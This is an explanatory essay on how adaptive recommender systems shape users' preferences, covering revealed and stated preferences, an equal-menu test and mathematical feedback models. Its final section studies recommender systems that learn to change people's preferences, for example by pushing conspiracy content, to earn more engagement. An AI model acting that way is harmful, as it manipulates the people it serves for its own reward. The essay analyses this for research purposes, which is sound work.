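# How environments that adapt to a user's revealed preferences affect those preferences

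## What an adaptive environment observes and what it can change

An adaptive environment is a system that keeps changing what it offers a person based on that person's observed behaviour. Social media feeds are the best-known kind. Some video games also adjust their difficulty to the player, tutoring programs use a student's earlier answers to pick the next exercise, and chatbots can fit their replies to what a user has told them. Researchers disagree about how such systems affect people's tastes over months or years. If a feed shows somebody more and more cooking videos and that person watches them, the feed may have matched a taste the person already had or helped to create one, and the activity log can look the same in both cases.

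### The loop

Every adaptive environment repeats four steps. It offers something, the person responds, it updates its user model (its estimate of what the person wants or will do), and it uses the updated model to determine the next offer.

On the video app TikTok, the offer is the "For You" feed, and the response is whatever the viewer watches, likes or shares. TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* explains that the software uses these signals to estimate how likely the viewer is to interact with each candidate video, then serves the videos that score highest. Accounts differ on what starts this loop for new users. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues stress implicit signals, such as how long a newcomer watches a video, while TikTok (2023) mentions interests that new users express.

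Games and tutoring programs can run the same loop. Suppose a shooting game puts ten enemies in a room and the player dies three times. The software lowers its estimate of the player's skill and puts six enemies in the next room. A tutoring program might offer a sum of two fractions with different denominators. If the pupil gets it wrong, the program lowers its estimate of the chance that the pupil has mastered the skill, and the next sum has a common denominator. In both cases the user model concerns ability more than taste, though a player who keeps getting comfortable rooms may come to like them.

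Parts of the system other than the user model also change. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page the company updated in June 2026, notes that the ranking models and their input signals change frequently. A person's feed can therefore change even when their behaviour has not.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) formally models the loop between a recommender and its user. At each step, the user has preferences that nobody observes directly. The recommender shows a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. The next slate depends on all the previous slates and picks. The user's internal state also changes over time, and the slate affects how it changes. The system therefore observes the picks and controls the slate, and through the slate it may alter the preferences behind later picks.

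### Three kinds of preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938. He wanted a theory of consumer demand that didn't require measuring pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his wish to "start anew". Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes the original aim as getting away from subjective mental states altogether.

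A shopper who takes bundle x when bundle y was also available reveals a preference for x over y (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Under a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, the same shopper should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

The rule has two problems when applied to a feed. It requires that y was available, but a feed shows only a tiny part of its catalogue, so a viewer who never saw a documentary has revealed nothing about documentaries. The axiom also does not allow for people whose tastes change. Somebody who picks news over cooking in January and cooking over news in June may be inconsistent or may have acquired a new taste, and the choices alone do not show which. Feeds still rely largely on this idea. *Compass* (2026), a paper on feed design, traces the practice of learning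 from clicks, watch time and likes to revealed preference in economics.

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may not answer honestly and that a question's wording can sway their answers. But people also know things about themselves that their records don't contain. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. The dataset included later ratings for 551 of these forecasts, from 277 members. The forecasts correlated 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained.

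That gap is large, but the evidence has limits. The trained recommenders ranked an individual member's films about as accurately as the member did. Members also left 98.8 per cent of the prompts unanswered, so the forecasts come from a small and probably keen minority. Finally, the outcome was a rating, which is itself a kind of statement. People can evidently forecast their own ratings, but it remains unclear how well they can forecast what they will click on when they are tired.

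Platforms have started to take users' statements about their interests as input. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that in October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words, though Meta combines these descriptions with its existing signals. Someone still has to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

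An endorsed preference is one that a person still approves of after informed reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a more demanding version, Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences", which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to determine what these would be for an actual person. Franklin and colleagues also note that calm reflection is itself a standard that a person may not accept, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

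### Why behaviour can mislead

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithm designers wrongly assume that users' behaviour shows what they would rationally prefer and what is good for them. Behaviour can also come from habit or impulse. Most smokers want to quit, so an algorithm trained on their habitual behaviour would learn a preference that many of them reject. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films they think they should see, then stream, on impulse, the lowbrow shows that the service recommends.

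In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) show how one person can reveal two opposite preferences. In their example, an investment costs 4 units on the day it is made and returns 6 units one period later, and the person counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Beforehand, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to make it. On the day, the cost counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. A system that recorded only the choice on the day would treat the person as never having wanted the investment. A video feed is close to this case, because almost all the choices a user makes during an evening of watching are about what to watch now.

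The options people are shown, and which one is the default, can affect their choices as much as anything about the people themselves. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 per cent were in the plan six months after being hired. When they were enrolled automatically but could leave, the figure was 86 to 96 per cent. An algorithm trained on choices made under the first rule would infer that workers care little about saving, while one trained under the second would infer that nearly all of them want to save. Morewedge and colleagues make the same point with a similar savings example, and observe that algorithms often cannot detect such influences without a control group.

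Even an accurate record of what someone did doesn't show why they did it. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness, and whose feed may keep returning to the disease after the test results prove reassuring. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behaviour cannot reveal second-order preferences, meaning preferences about what one's preferences should be. A click on celebrity gossip looks the same whether or not the person wishes they were less drawn to it.

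Behaviour is still useful evidence of preferences. Morewedge and colleagues accept that choices can reveal unknown preferences, and they oppose replacing behavioural evidence with questionnaires because people often cannot explain their preferences. They would rather compare the two kinds of evidence and examine where they differ.

### Four explanations and a baseline

In an invented example, cooking rises from 50 per cent of the videos a user watches in January to 80 per cent by June. Four explanations for this rise involve the adaptive system.

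In preference discovery, the environment detects a preference the user already had and does not change it. She liked cooking videos all along, but in January the system was offering her too few of them. (Economists also use "preference discovery" to mean people finding out their own tastes, as in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026).) In narrowed exposure, her behaviour narrows because the system shows her fewer options, but her preference stays the same. In entrenchment, the environment makes a preference she already had stronger or harder to leave. In a preference shift, the environment leads her to prefer something else, such as cooking videos over the other videos she used to favour.

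Natural evolution is the way her preferences would have changed without the system, perhaps because she moved into a flat with a decent kitchen. People's tastes drift anyway, so any claim about the system's effect has to start from this baseline.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to see the difference in the record. Carroll and colleagues assume that a person's chance of picking an item rises with how common it is on the menu and how well it fits the person's preferences. Under their rule, if there are two kinds of video, cooking and everything else, the odds that the person watches cooking equal the odds of cooking on the menu times the odds that the person would pick cooking from a menu with as many cooking videos as others.

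In June her odds of choosing cooking are 80 to 20, or 4. A person with no preference either way would have the same odds if the menu had four cooking videos for each non-cooking video (4 × 1). So would a person who picks cooking two times in three from an equal menu, if the menu had two cooking videos for each non-cooking video (2 × 2). The table gives one possible history for each explanation, in rounded percentages. Every row produces the same record, 50 per cent in January and 80 per cent in June. The comparison users in the last column started with her tastes but had a feed that did not adapt.

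| Explanation | Cooking on her menu, January → June | Her cooking choices from an equal menu, January → June | Comparison users' cooking choices from an equal menu, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference discovery | 33 → 67 | 67 → 67 | 67 |
| Narrowed exposure | 50 → 80 | 50 → 50 | 50 |
| Entrenchment | 45 → 67 | 55 → 67 | 55 |
| Preference shift | 60 → 67 | 40 → 67 | 40 |
| Natural evolution | 50 → 67 | 50 → 67 | 67 |

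### The equal-menu test

If she chose from the equal menu in June with the adaptive system switched off, a drop back to 50 per cent cooking would mean that narrowed exposure accounts for the rise. If she picked cooking 67 per cent of the time, the other four histories would all still be possible. An equal menu in January would have confirmed or ruled out preference discovery, since under that explanation her choices from an equal menu never change. It would also have distinguished entrenchment from a preference shift by showing whether she already favoured cooking.

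No test of this one user can separate the system's effect from the natural evolution of her taste, because nobody can observe her over the same six months without the feed. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, ideally randomly assigned, whose offers do not adapt and who later face the same equal menu. The feed did not cause the change if the comparison users also pick cooking 67 per cent of the time, but it did if they stay at 40 or 55 per cent. The 80 per cent figure overstates her taste for cooking in every row, because the menu had also tilted towards it.

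The comparison feed is never quite neutral, because even a random feed exposes people to particular content. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who had access to all content and the ability to take it in. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that shows random slates to approximate how preferences would naturally evolve, and they try this only on simulated users. The test measures the effect of adaptation relative to a particular alternative, which a study should name.

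Even the menu is hard to establish on a real platform. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app. The logged recommendation lists contained the articles people clicked 11.29 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 9.13 per cent predicted by a baseline drawn from the same dates. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, so an investigator who took the recommendation list for the whole menu would get the multiplication wrong.

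The equal menu also has weaknesses. A habit can outlast the system that formed it, so a test on the first day may pick up routine that fades within weeks. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used the site 22 per cent less, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habitual. Repeating the test after a break helps with this problem. The test also can't distinguish a person who discovers a liking for cooking by trying it from a person whose taste the feed has changed. And menus affect choices in ways that simple rules miss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl but takes the apple when there is an orange as well. The test yields a user's revealed preference under fair conditions, but to learn whether she endorses it, someone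 has to ask her and give her time to think.

Few studies of feeds, games, tutoring programs or chatbots include all of these parts, and the closer a study comes to including them all, the stronger its evidence. Some researchers rely on indirect signs. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) tracked the share of celebrity content in users' recommendations after a campaign on a platform. The share rose most among users with moderate earlier exposure, with relative increases of 1.13 and 1.71 per cent, and hardly changed among those who already received a lot of it. The paper takes this as a sign that the platform had learned about its users, because habit should have led users to repeat old viewing patterns. That interpretation is reasonable, but the study measured what the system offered, and users could have formed habits at the same time.

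AI systems that infer human values from behaviour face the same problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot determine both how rational a person is and what the person prefers without making assumptions about values. If the system has also influenced the behaviour, it can wrongly infer that its own effect reflects the person's wishes. This can happen whether or not its training rewards it for changing people, and regardless of which of their preferences ought to count.

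## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

A platform records users' choices but not the preferences behind them. In a mathematical model, the researcher represents a preference as a number, chooses a rule for how it changes, and calculates those changes step by step. These models show what would happen if people's preferences followed the rule, but not whether they do. One result is that a system can strengthen a preference even when changing users is not its objective.

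### A small lean that grows

Suppose a feed covers two topics, A and B. A user prefers A with strength p, a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference either way. The system knows p and gives topic A this share of the feed:

f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Squaring makes the feed lean further than the user does. After each round of viewing, p moves a tenth of the way towards the share:

new p = p + 0.1 × (f(p) − p)

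At p = 0.55 the share is 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 0.60, so p rises to about 0.555. That raises the next share to 0.61, and p keeps rising, to 0.62 after 10 rounds, 0.76 after 20 and 0.89 after 30. A user who starts at 0.45 moves towards B at the same pace. The two users start 10 percentage points apart and are 78 points apart after 30 rounds, although the system responds only to their current tastes.

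The model has three fixed points, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the share equals p and p stops changing. The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable. When p is close to 0.5, the share is about twice as far from 0.5 as p is, so each round increases p's distance from 0.5 by about 10%. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are stable because small departures from them shrink.

If the system splits a fraction e of its items evenly between the two topics and chooses the rest as before, the stable points move inwards, to 0.5 ± √((0.5 − e)/2). For e = 0.2 they are about 0.11 and 0.89, and for e = 0.4 about 0.28 and 0.72. Once e reaches 0.5, the only fixed point is 0.5, and it is stable. This stops the amplification, but somebody who started at 0.8 slowly loses that preference, so a balanced feed also changes people if exposure shapes taste.

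If the share simply equals p, nothing moves, because the feed never gets ahead of the user. So amplification in this example needs two things: exposure has to affect taste, and the feed has to over-represent what the user already prefers. (The standstill also depends on the feed showing exact shares. If it showed one randomly drawn item per round, and p moved a tenth of the way towards that item's topic, luck would eventually carry every user to 0 or 1. A user at 0.55 would have a 55 per cent chance of ending at 1, so the average preference across many such users would stay where it was.)

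### The recommender as a control system

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this kind of loop in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. The user's opinion is the state of the system, the recommendation is the input, and clicks and viewing time are the output. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct departures from a target, while an engagement-driven feed can create positive feedback, which enlarges them.

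Their basic example uses the update rule above with a simpler recommender. Users with an opinion above 0.5 get only content at 1, and everyone else gets only content at 0. Two groups that start just either side of 0.5 end up at opposite extremes. Replacing a fraction of the recommendations with random content damps this effect, so opinions fluctuate short of the extremes.

The more sharply a feed favours the leading topic, the more random items are needed to offset its effect on preferences. With half the items random, the average recommendation to a user above the midpoint is still 0.75 under the all-or-nothing rule, so that user still clearly prefers one topic. Under the squared rule, the same share of random items would bring every user's preference to 0.5.

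The control view also explains why a single correction may not last. If a campaign brought the user in the worked example from 0.9 down to 0.6 and the feed then went back to normal, the loop would undo the change in about 24 rounds.

In simulations with 100 users, De Pasquale and colleagues found that more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. But they assumed that engagement rises with agreement, and they acknowledge that people also engage with things that offend them. They expect a better trade-off from a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint some exposure and picks items the user would find relevant in other ways.

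### Interest that depends on the response

In these examples, a user's taste moves towards whatever appears on the screen. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the change depends on how the user responds. The user has an interest level μ in each item, positive for interest and negative for dislike, and clicks with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)). In the paper's simulations, a click raises μ by a step δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so each showing raises interest by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1 each showing lowers interest by the same average amount, so indifference (μ = 0) is unstable here too.

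Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value, and they prove two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. Even a number that goes up or down by one on each coin toss meets this condition, with no reinforcement. Strong degeneracy, in which interest moves off in one direction and never returns, also requires steps of limited size and an average outward push that never fades.

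The click rule meets the stronger conditions when δ is positive. In the simulations, though, δ ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, which then keeps returning towards zero. Interest in those items therefore does not diverge, although the paper states that interest in every item does.

In this model the recommender affects how fast interests degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 steps. Degeneration was fastest with a recommender that picked the items with the largest δ, followed by one with exact data on the user's interests, two standard learning methods that mix familiar items with untried ones, and a random feed. Under every recommender except the random one, the top interests soon narrowed to five items. More accurate prediction therefore did not slow degeneration and, if anything, sped it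 up. Adding a little noise to the recommender with exact data made degeneration worse, because the noise led it to show items whose appeal grew faster. The best remedies were constant exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to be shown again indefinitely.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that these items are unrelated, so a click on one thriller doesn't help predict a click on the next. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score s. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and it recommends items with probability proportional to exp(βs), so a higher β concentrates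 the feed on the items with the highest scores. After each response, the system adjusts the user's numbers to improve its predictions.

The user's true probability of liking an item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

true probability = predicted probability + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × exp(−s²)

γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the total between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the system predicts that the user will like the item 62 per cent of the time, but the user likes it 79 per cent of the time. The system raises its estimate to close the gap, but the true probability depends on the estimate, so it rises too.

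Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary along every dimension, a user's preferences stay fixed only if the user starts with none. Otherwise, the overall size of the numbers representing those preferences increases at every step. In simulations, including some that started from real film and song ratings, items separated into those the user was almost certain to like and those the user was almost certain to dislike. Even when niche content made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue, its share of the recommendations kept rising for users who leaned towards it.

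The premise already contains much of this result. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes its main assumption, in a plain-language summary, as users slightly reinforcing their own opinions. The proof adds that any sensitivity, however small, leaves the user without a stable resting point. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) also points out a problem with cause and effect, which is that the system's estimate acts directly on the user's true preferences. Under the formula, a change in the estimate alters how much someone would like a video they have never seen.

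Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week contained borderline nudity, and for 37,000 of these users they cut the scores of such videos by 90 per cent. Over three weeks, this group saw fewer such videos than a control group of the same size, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. This result supports the remedy, but the experiment did not measure whether users' tastes had changed.

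### When almost any liked item will do

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After the user consumes an item, the new taste is

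old taste + η × affinity × item,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets the size of the step. A liked item pulls the taste towards itself, and a disliked item pushes it away.

If the system recommends one liked item over and over, the user's taste converges on it. The tangent of the angle between them shrinks by a factor of 1 + η with each viewing. If the item starts at 60 degrees from the user's taste (an affinity of 0.5) and η is 0.1, the affinity rises to 0.83 after 10 viewings and 0.97 after 20.

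Recommending any item that the user likes even slightly therefore does almost as well in the long run as recommending the best match in the catalogue. The total loss from choosing a poorer match stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. High and rising ratings therefore don't prove that the system found what the user originally wanted. If many users with different tastes share the same nearest item, they all converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

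In this model, a system can recommend things a user likes without changing the user's taste by showing a random mix of items whose pulls on that taste balance. For example, someone whose taste lies midway between two films, and fairly close to both, would see each of them half the time. Always showing the closest item fails because it keeps pulling the user's taste toward that item. The proof requires a sufficiently varied catalogue and a user whose sensitivity to recommendations fades over time. The system must also know the user's initial taste or work it out from the user's reactions, which themselves change that taste.

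### How much rests on the assumed rule

All these models produce amplification, but they differ on what happens when a person sees something they dislike. This difference matters a great deal for the usual remedy, a more mixed feed.

| Assumed rule | Effect of showing a disliked item | Long-run effect of a random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Taste moves towards whatever appears (worked example) | Dislike weakens | Taste settles around the middle |
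| Clicks raise interest and ignored items lose it (Jiang and colleagues, positive δ) | Dislike usually deepens | Interests still run to extremes, slowly |
| Liked items attract and disliked ones repel (Dean and Morgenstern) | Dislike deepens | Taste moves towards a direction set by the mix, or its opposite |
| Taste returns to a personal baseline (Curmei and colleagues) | No lasting effect | Taste returns to the baseline |

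Curmei and colleagues based their rules on effects known in psychology. Under mere exposure, the rule in the worked example, people come to like what they encounter often. Under their version of operant conditioning, people come to like content more when it beats their expectations and less when it disappoints. Simulated users under this rule went through cycles in which they grew keener on a repeated item until their expectations caught up, then became bored and eventually took up something else. Under hedonic adaptation, people's preferences drift back to a baseline whatever the feed shows them.

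In the worked example, adding a pull of this last kind limits how far the feed strengthens the preference. If p also moves a tenth of the way back towards a personal baseline of 0.55 in each round, p settles at about 0.69 instead of heading for 1. Measuring how strong this pull is in real people requires experiments.

Curmei and colleagues also criticise the model of Jiang and colleagues for implausibly predicting unlimited interest in an item. The criticism is weaker than it looks, because the click probability in that model can never exceed 1, and an appendix extends the theorems to interest that stays within a bounded range. It is still doubtful that people's interests end up at the ends of that range, where a user would, for example, click on every cooking video forever.

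### Narrowing with fixed tastes

Behaviour can also narrow in a model where preferences stay fixed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users and fixed how much each would enjoy every item. They measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap when the same users had an ideal recommender with data on what everyone would enjoy.

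When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. When they retrained the recommenders at every step, on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, every type of recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, with no matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment generally resembled their nearest neighbours more. Only narrowed exposure can explain these results, because the simulated users, if offered the same options at the end as at the start, would make the same choices.

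The population of a platform can shift in the same way. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. It finds something to recommend to the first group 40 per cent of the time and to the second 50 per cent of the time. Users who get no recommendation leave, and their replacements tend to come from whichever group is larger, so the first group eventually shrinks to a small minority. *Stay or Stray* (2026) also keeps preferences fixed, while mainstream and niche users arrive with probabilities that vary over time. Average taste on such a platform could change steadily even though no individual's taste had changed.

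### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but consumption across all users less varied. This can happen if the recommender adds the same items to everyone's consumption. Suppose one listener plays only jazz and another only folk, and a recommender leads both to spend half their time on the same pop album. Each now listens to a wider range of music, but half of all listening goes to one album. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchases.

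A few months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reconsidered it in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They simulated 24 months of shopping and music listening with eight recommenders, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each time a simulated user picked an item, there was a fixed chance that the pick came from a list of 20 recommendations. They called this chance the adoption rate and varied it from 0 to 1. Otherwise the user chose from a personal set of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent the user's own past favourites and 20 per cent unfamiliar items. The recommender retrained once a month on the accumulated choices.

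The study measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as it concentrates on a few. At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening clearly more evenly, while the difference on Amazon was small. The concentration of collective demand changed little on Last.fm but generally rose with adoption on Amazon. The rise was largest under a recommender called SpectralCF, where the coefficient went from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption.

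Over time, however, individual consumption became steadily less even in both datasets, at all adoption rates and with every recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, because adoption mainly sets the initial level of diversity, which the feedback loop then reduces.

The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. The decline appeared at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender alone cannot explain it. A more likely source is the model of users' own choices, which the simulation also updates every month and which draws heavily on past favourites and popular items. The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought three things once each has a perfectly even record, and repeat purchases make it less even although the person's taste is the same. Isolating the recommender's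 effect requires comparing users who follow it with users who do not, and on Last.fm that comparison still favours those who follow it.

However, listening can become more even without users exploring more. Under SpectralCF, the number of different listeners per artist on Last.fm barely changed from the original data. Users were spreading their listening more evenly over music they already played.

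Steering users' preferences can even produce variety. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that kept pushing simulated users' tastes further in whatever direction they had last moved. Under the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity because it moved users' preferences in circles.

Barlacchi and colleagues always retrained monthly, so their results cannot show whether more frequent updates would make things better or worse. Chaney and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing single with repeated training, and in their simulation repetition caused the excess similarity. Neither simulation is evidence that recommenders change what people prefer, because Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, and the simulated users of Barlacchi and colleagues follow a formula based on popularity and past choices, with no separate preference that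 could shift.

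## Whether a learning system gains by changing its user

A recommender can strengthen a taste simply by responding to it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a system that maximises clicks gets more of them by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by offering people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

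In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (writing as zdgroff) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences, but asked for evidence that any current system did. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it could be lost in noise or outweighed by the larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on. Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without wanting anything different from before.

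### By-product or gain

A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation. Extreme political content attracts clicks straight away, so a system that maximises clicks shows a lot of it, which makes some viewers more extreme. If so, training would have settled on the same recommendations without this effect, whereas on Russell's account it settles on them partly because they change viewers.

The feed and the viewers could look identical in both cases. Neither explanation requires the software to have intentions, since training keeps whatever scores best. To tell the explanations apart, the same commenter suggested asking whether training would still select a system that showed as much extreme content if that content did not make viewers more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would.

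Whether a system gains by changing its viewers affects the remedy. If the change is a by-product of one kind of content, showing less of that content should reduce it. But if changing viewers raises the system's score, a system that loses one way of changing them may find another.

For Russell's mechanism to work, the changed users must also click more. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

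### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often use a Markov decision process to describe a system that acts repeatedly. The process consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for the probability of each next situation, and a reward function R. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over its horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, so a system trained this way implicitly treats people's preferences as fixed.

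Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state θ puts on action a leading from s to s′, so the same person can value the same event differently in different cognitive states.

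Somebody has to decide which version does the scoring. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, usually count engagement as it happens. Each step then gets its score from the person as they are at that step:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight candidate objectives they compare. They define the natural evolution of a person's preferences as how those preferences change under a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for it makes the person's preferences evolve differently from this baseline.

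This definition also covers influence that is only a by-product. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting randomly, and random actions happen to change the user. By this definition the objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing the user adds nothing to the system's reward. So an influence incentive does not by itself show that Russell's explanation is right.

### When changing the person pays

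In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such content and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Doing nothing scores 0, while constant influence over H steps scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

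Constant influence scores −100 over one step, breaks even over two, and beats doing nothing from three steps onwards, reaching 800 over ten. By Bob's original preferences, the same ten steps would score −1,000. Here the system gains by changing Bob's preferences, because if they were fixed, every showing would score −100 and the best policy would be to leave him alone.

The system can gain by influencing a person even when both the original and the changed person prefer inaction. In another of the paper's examples, the original person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person values them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping on the tenth earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185, because the changed person scores both actions higher.

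Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether scores from different versions of a person belong on one scale. This is a serious objection to using the total to measure Bob's welfare. It matters less for predicting what a recommender will learn, because a system that counts clicks adds them up even if the user has changed.

The paper also proves a theorem for a restricted class of cases. The model is finite, every action has a certain outcome, and the person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed. Only a particular influence action, in a situation the system can reach, changes the person, who then never changes back. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than any policy can earn from the original one. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person. (Bob's case falls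 just outside the theorem because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar.)

The proof works because the loss from changing a user is fixed, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change loses 50 clicks and then yields an extra 0.1 clicks per recommendation, the system recovers the loss after 500 further recommendations. This leaves much of Freitas-Groff's challenge unanswered, because the theorem assumes that the changed user is worth more to the system, and it describes the best possible policy, whereas a real system has to find that policy in noisy data. A gain of 0.1 clicks that arrives hundreds of recommendations later would be hard to detect.

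### Why a short horizon is not a safe one

A system with a horizon of one step is optimized only for the user's next response, so its objective doesn't include later gains from changing the user. Such a system can still change the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts more engagement now but leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal user gives 2 clicks for news and 3 for clickbait, but that clickbait leaves the user disillusioned and giving only 1 click per step. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait because 3 is more than 2. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + (9 × 1) = 12 clicks, while nine steps of news followed by clickbait earn (9 × 2) + 3 = 21. Planning over all ten steps therefore protects the user until the last one, when there are no later clicks to lose. A system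 that replanned at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, would never reach a last step and would keep showing news.

The disillusionment is a by-product here, and it eventually costs the platform engagement. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues, who identify three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- The system becomes capable of kinds of influence that take many steps.
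- Influence with an early cost has more time to pay off.
- Long-term costs of influence start to count against it.

These effects can oppose each other even for a single kind of influence. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influencing the user gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A real platform can influence its users in many ways, so a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough to make encouraging addiction worthwhile.

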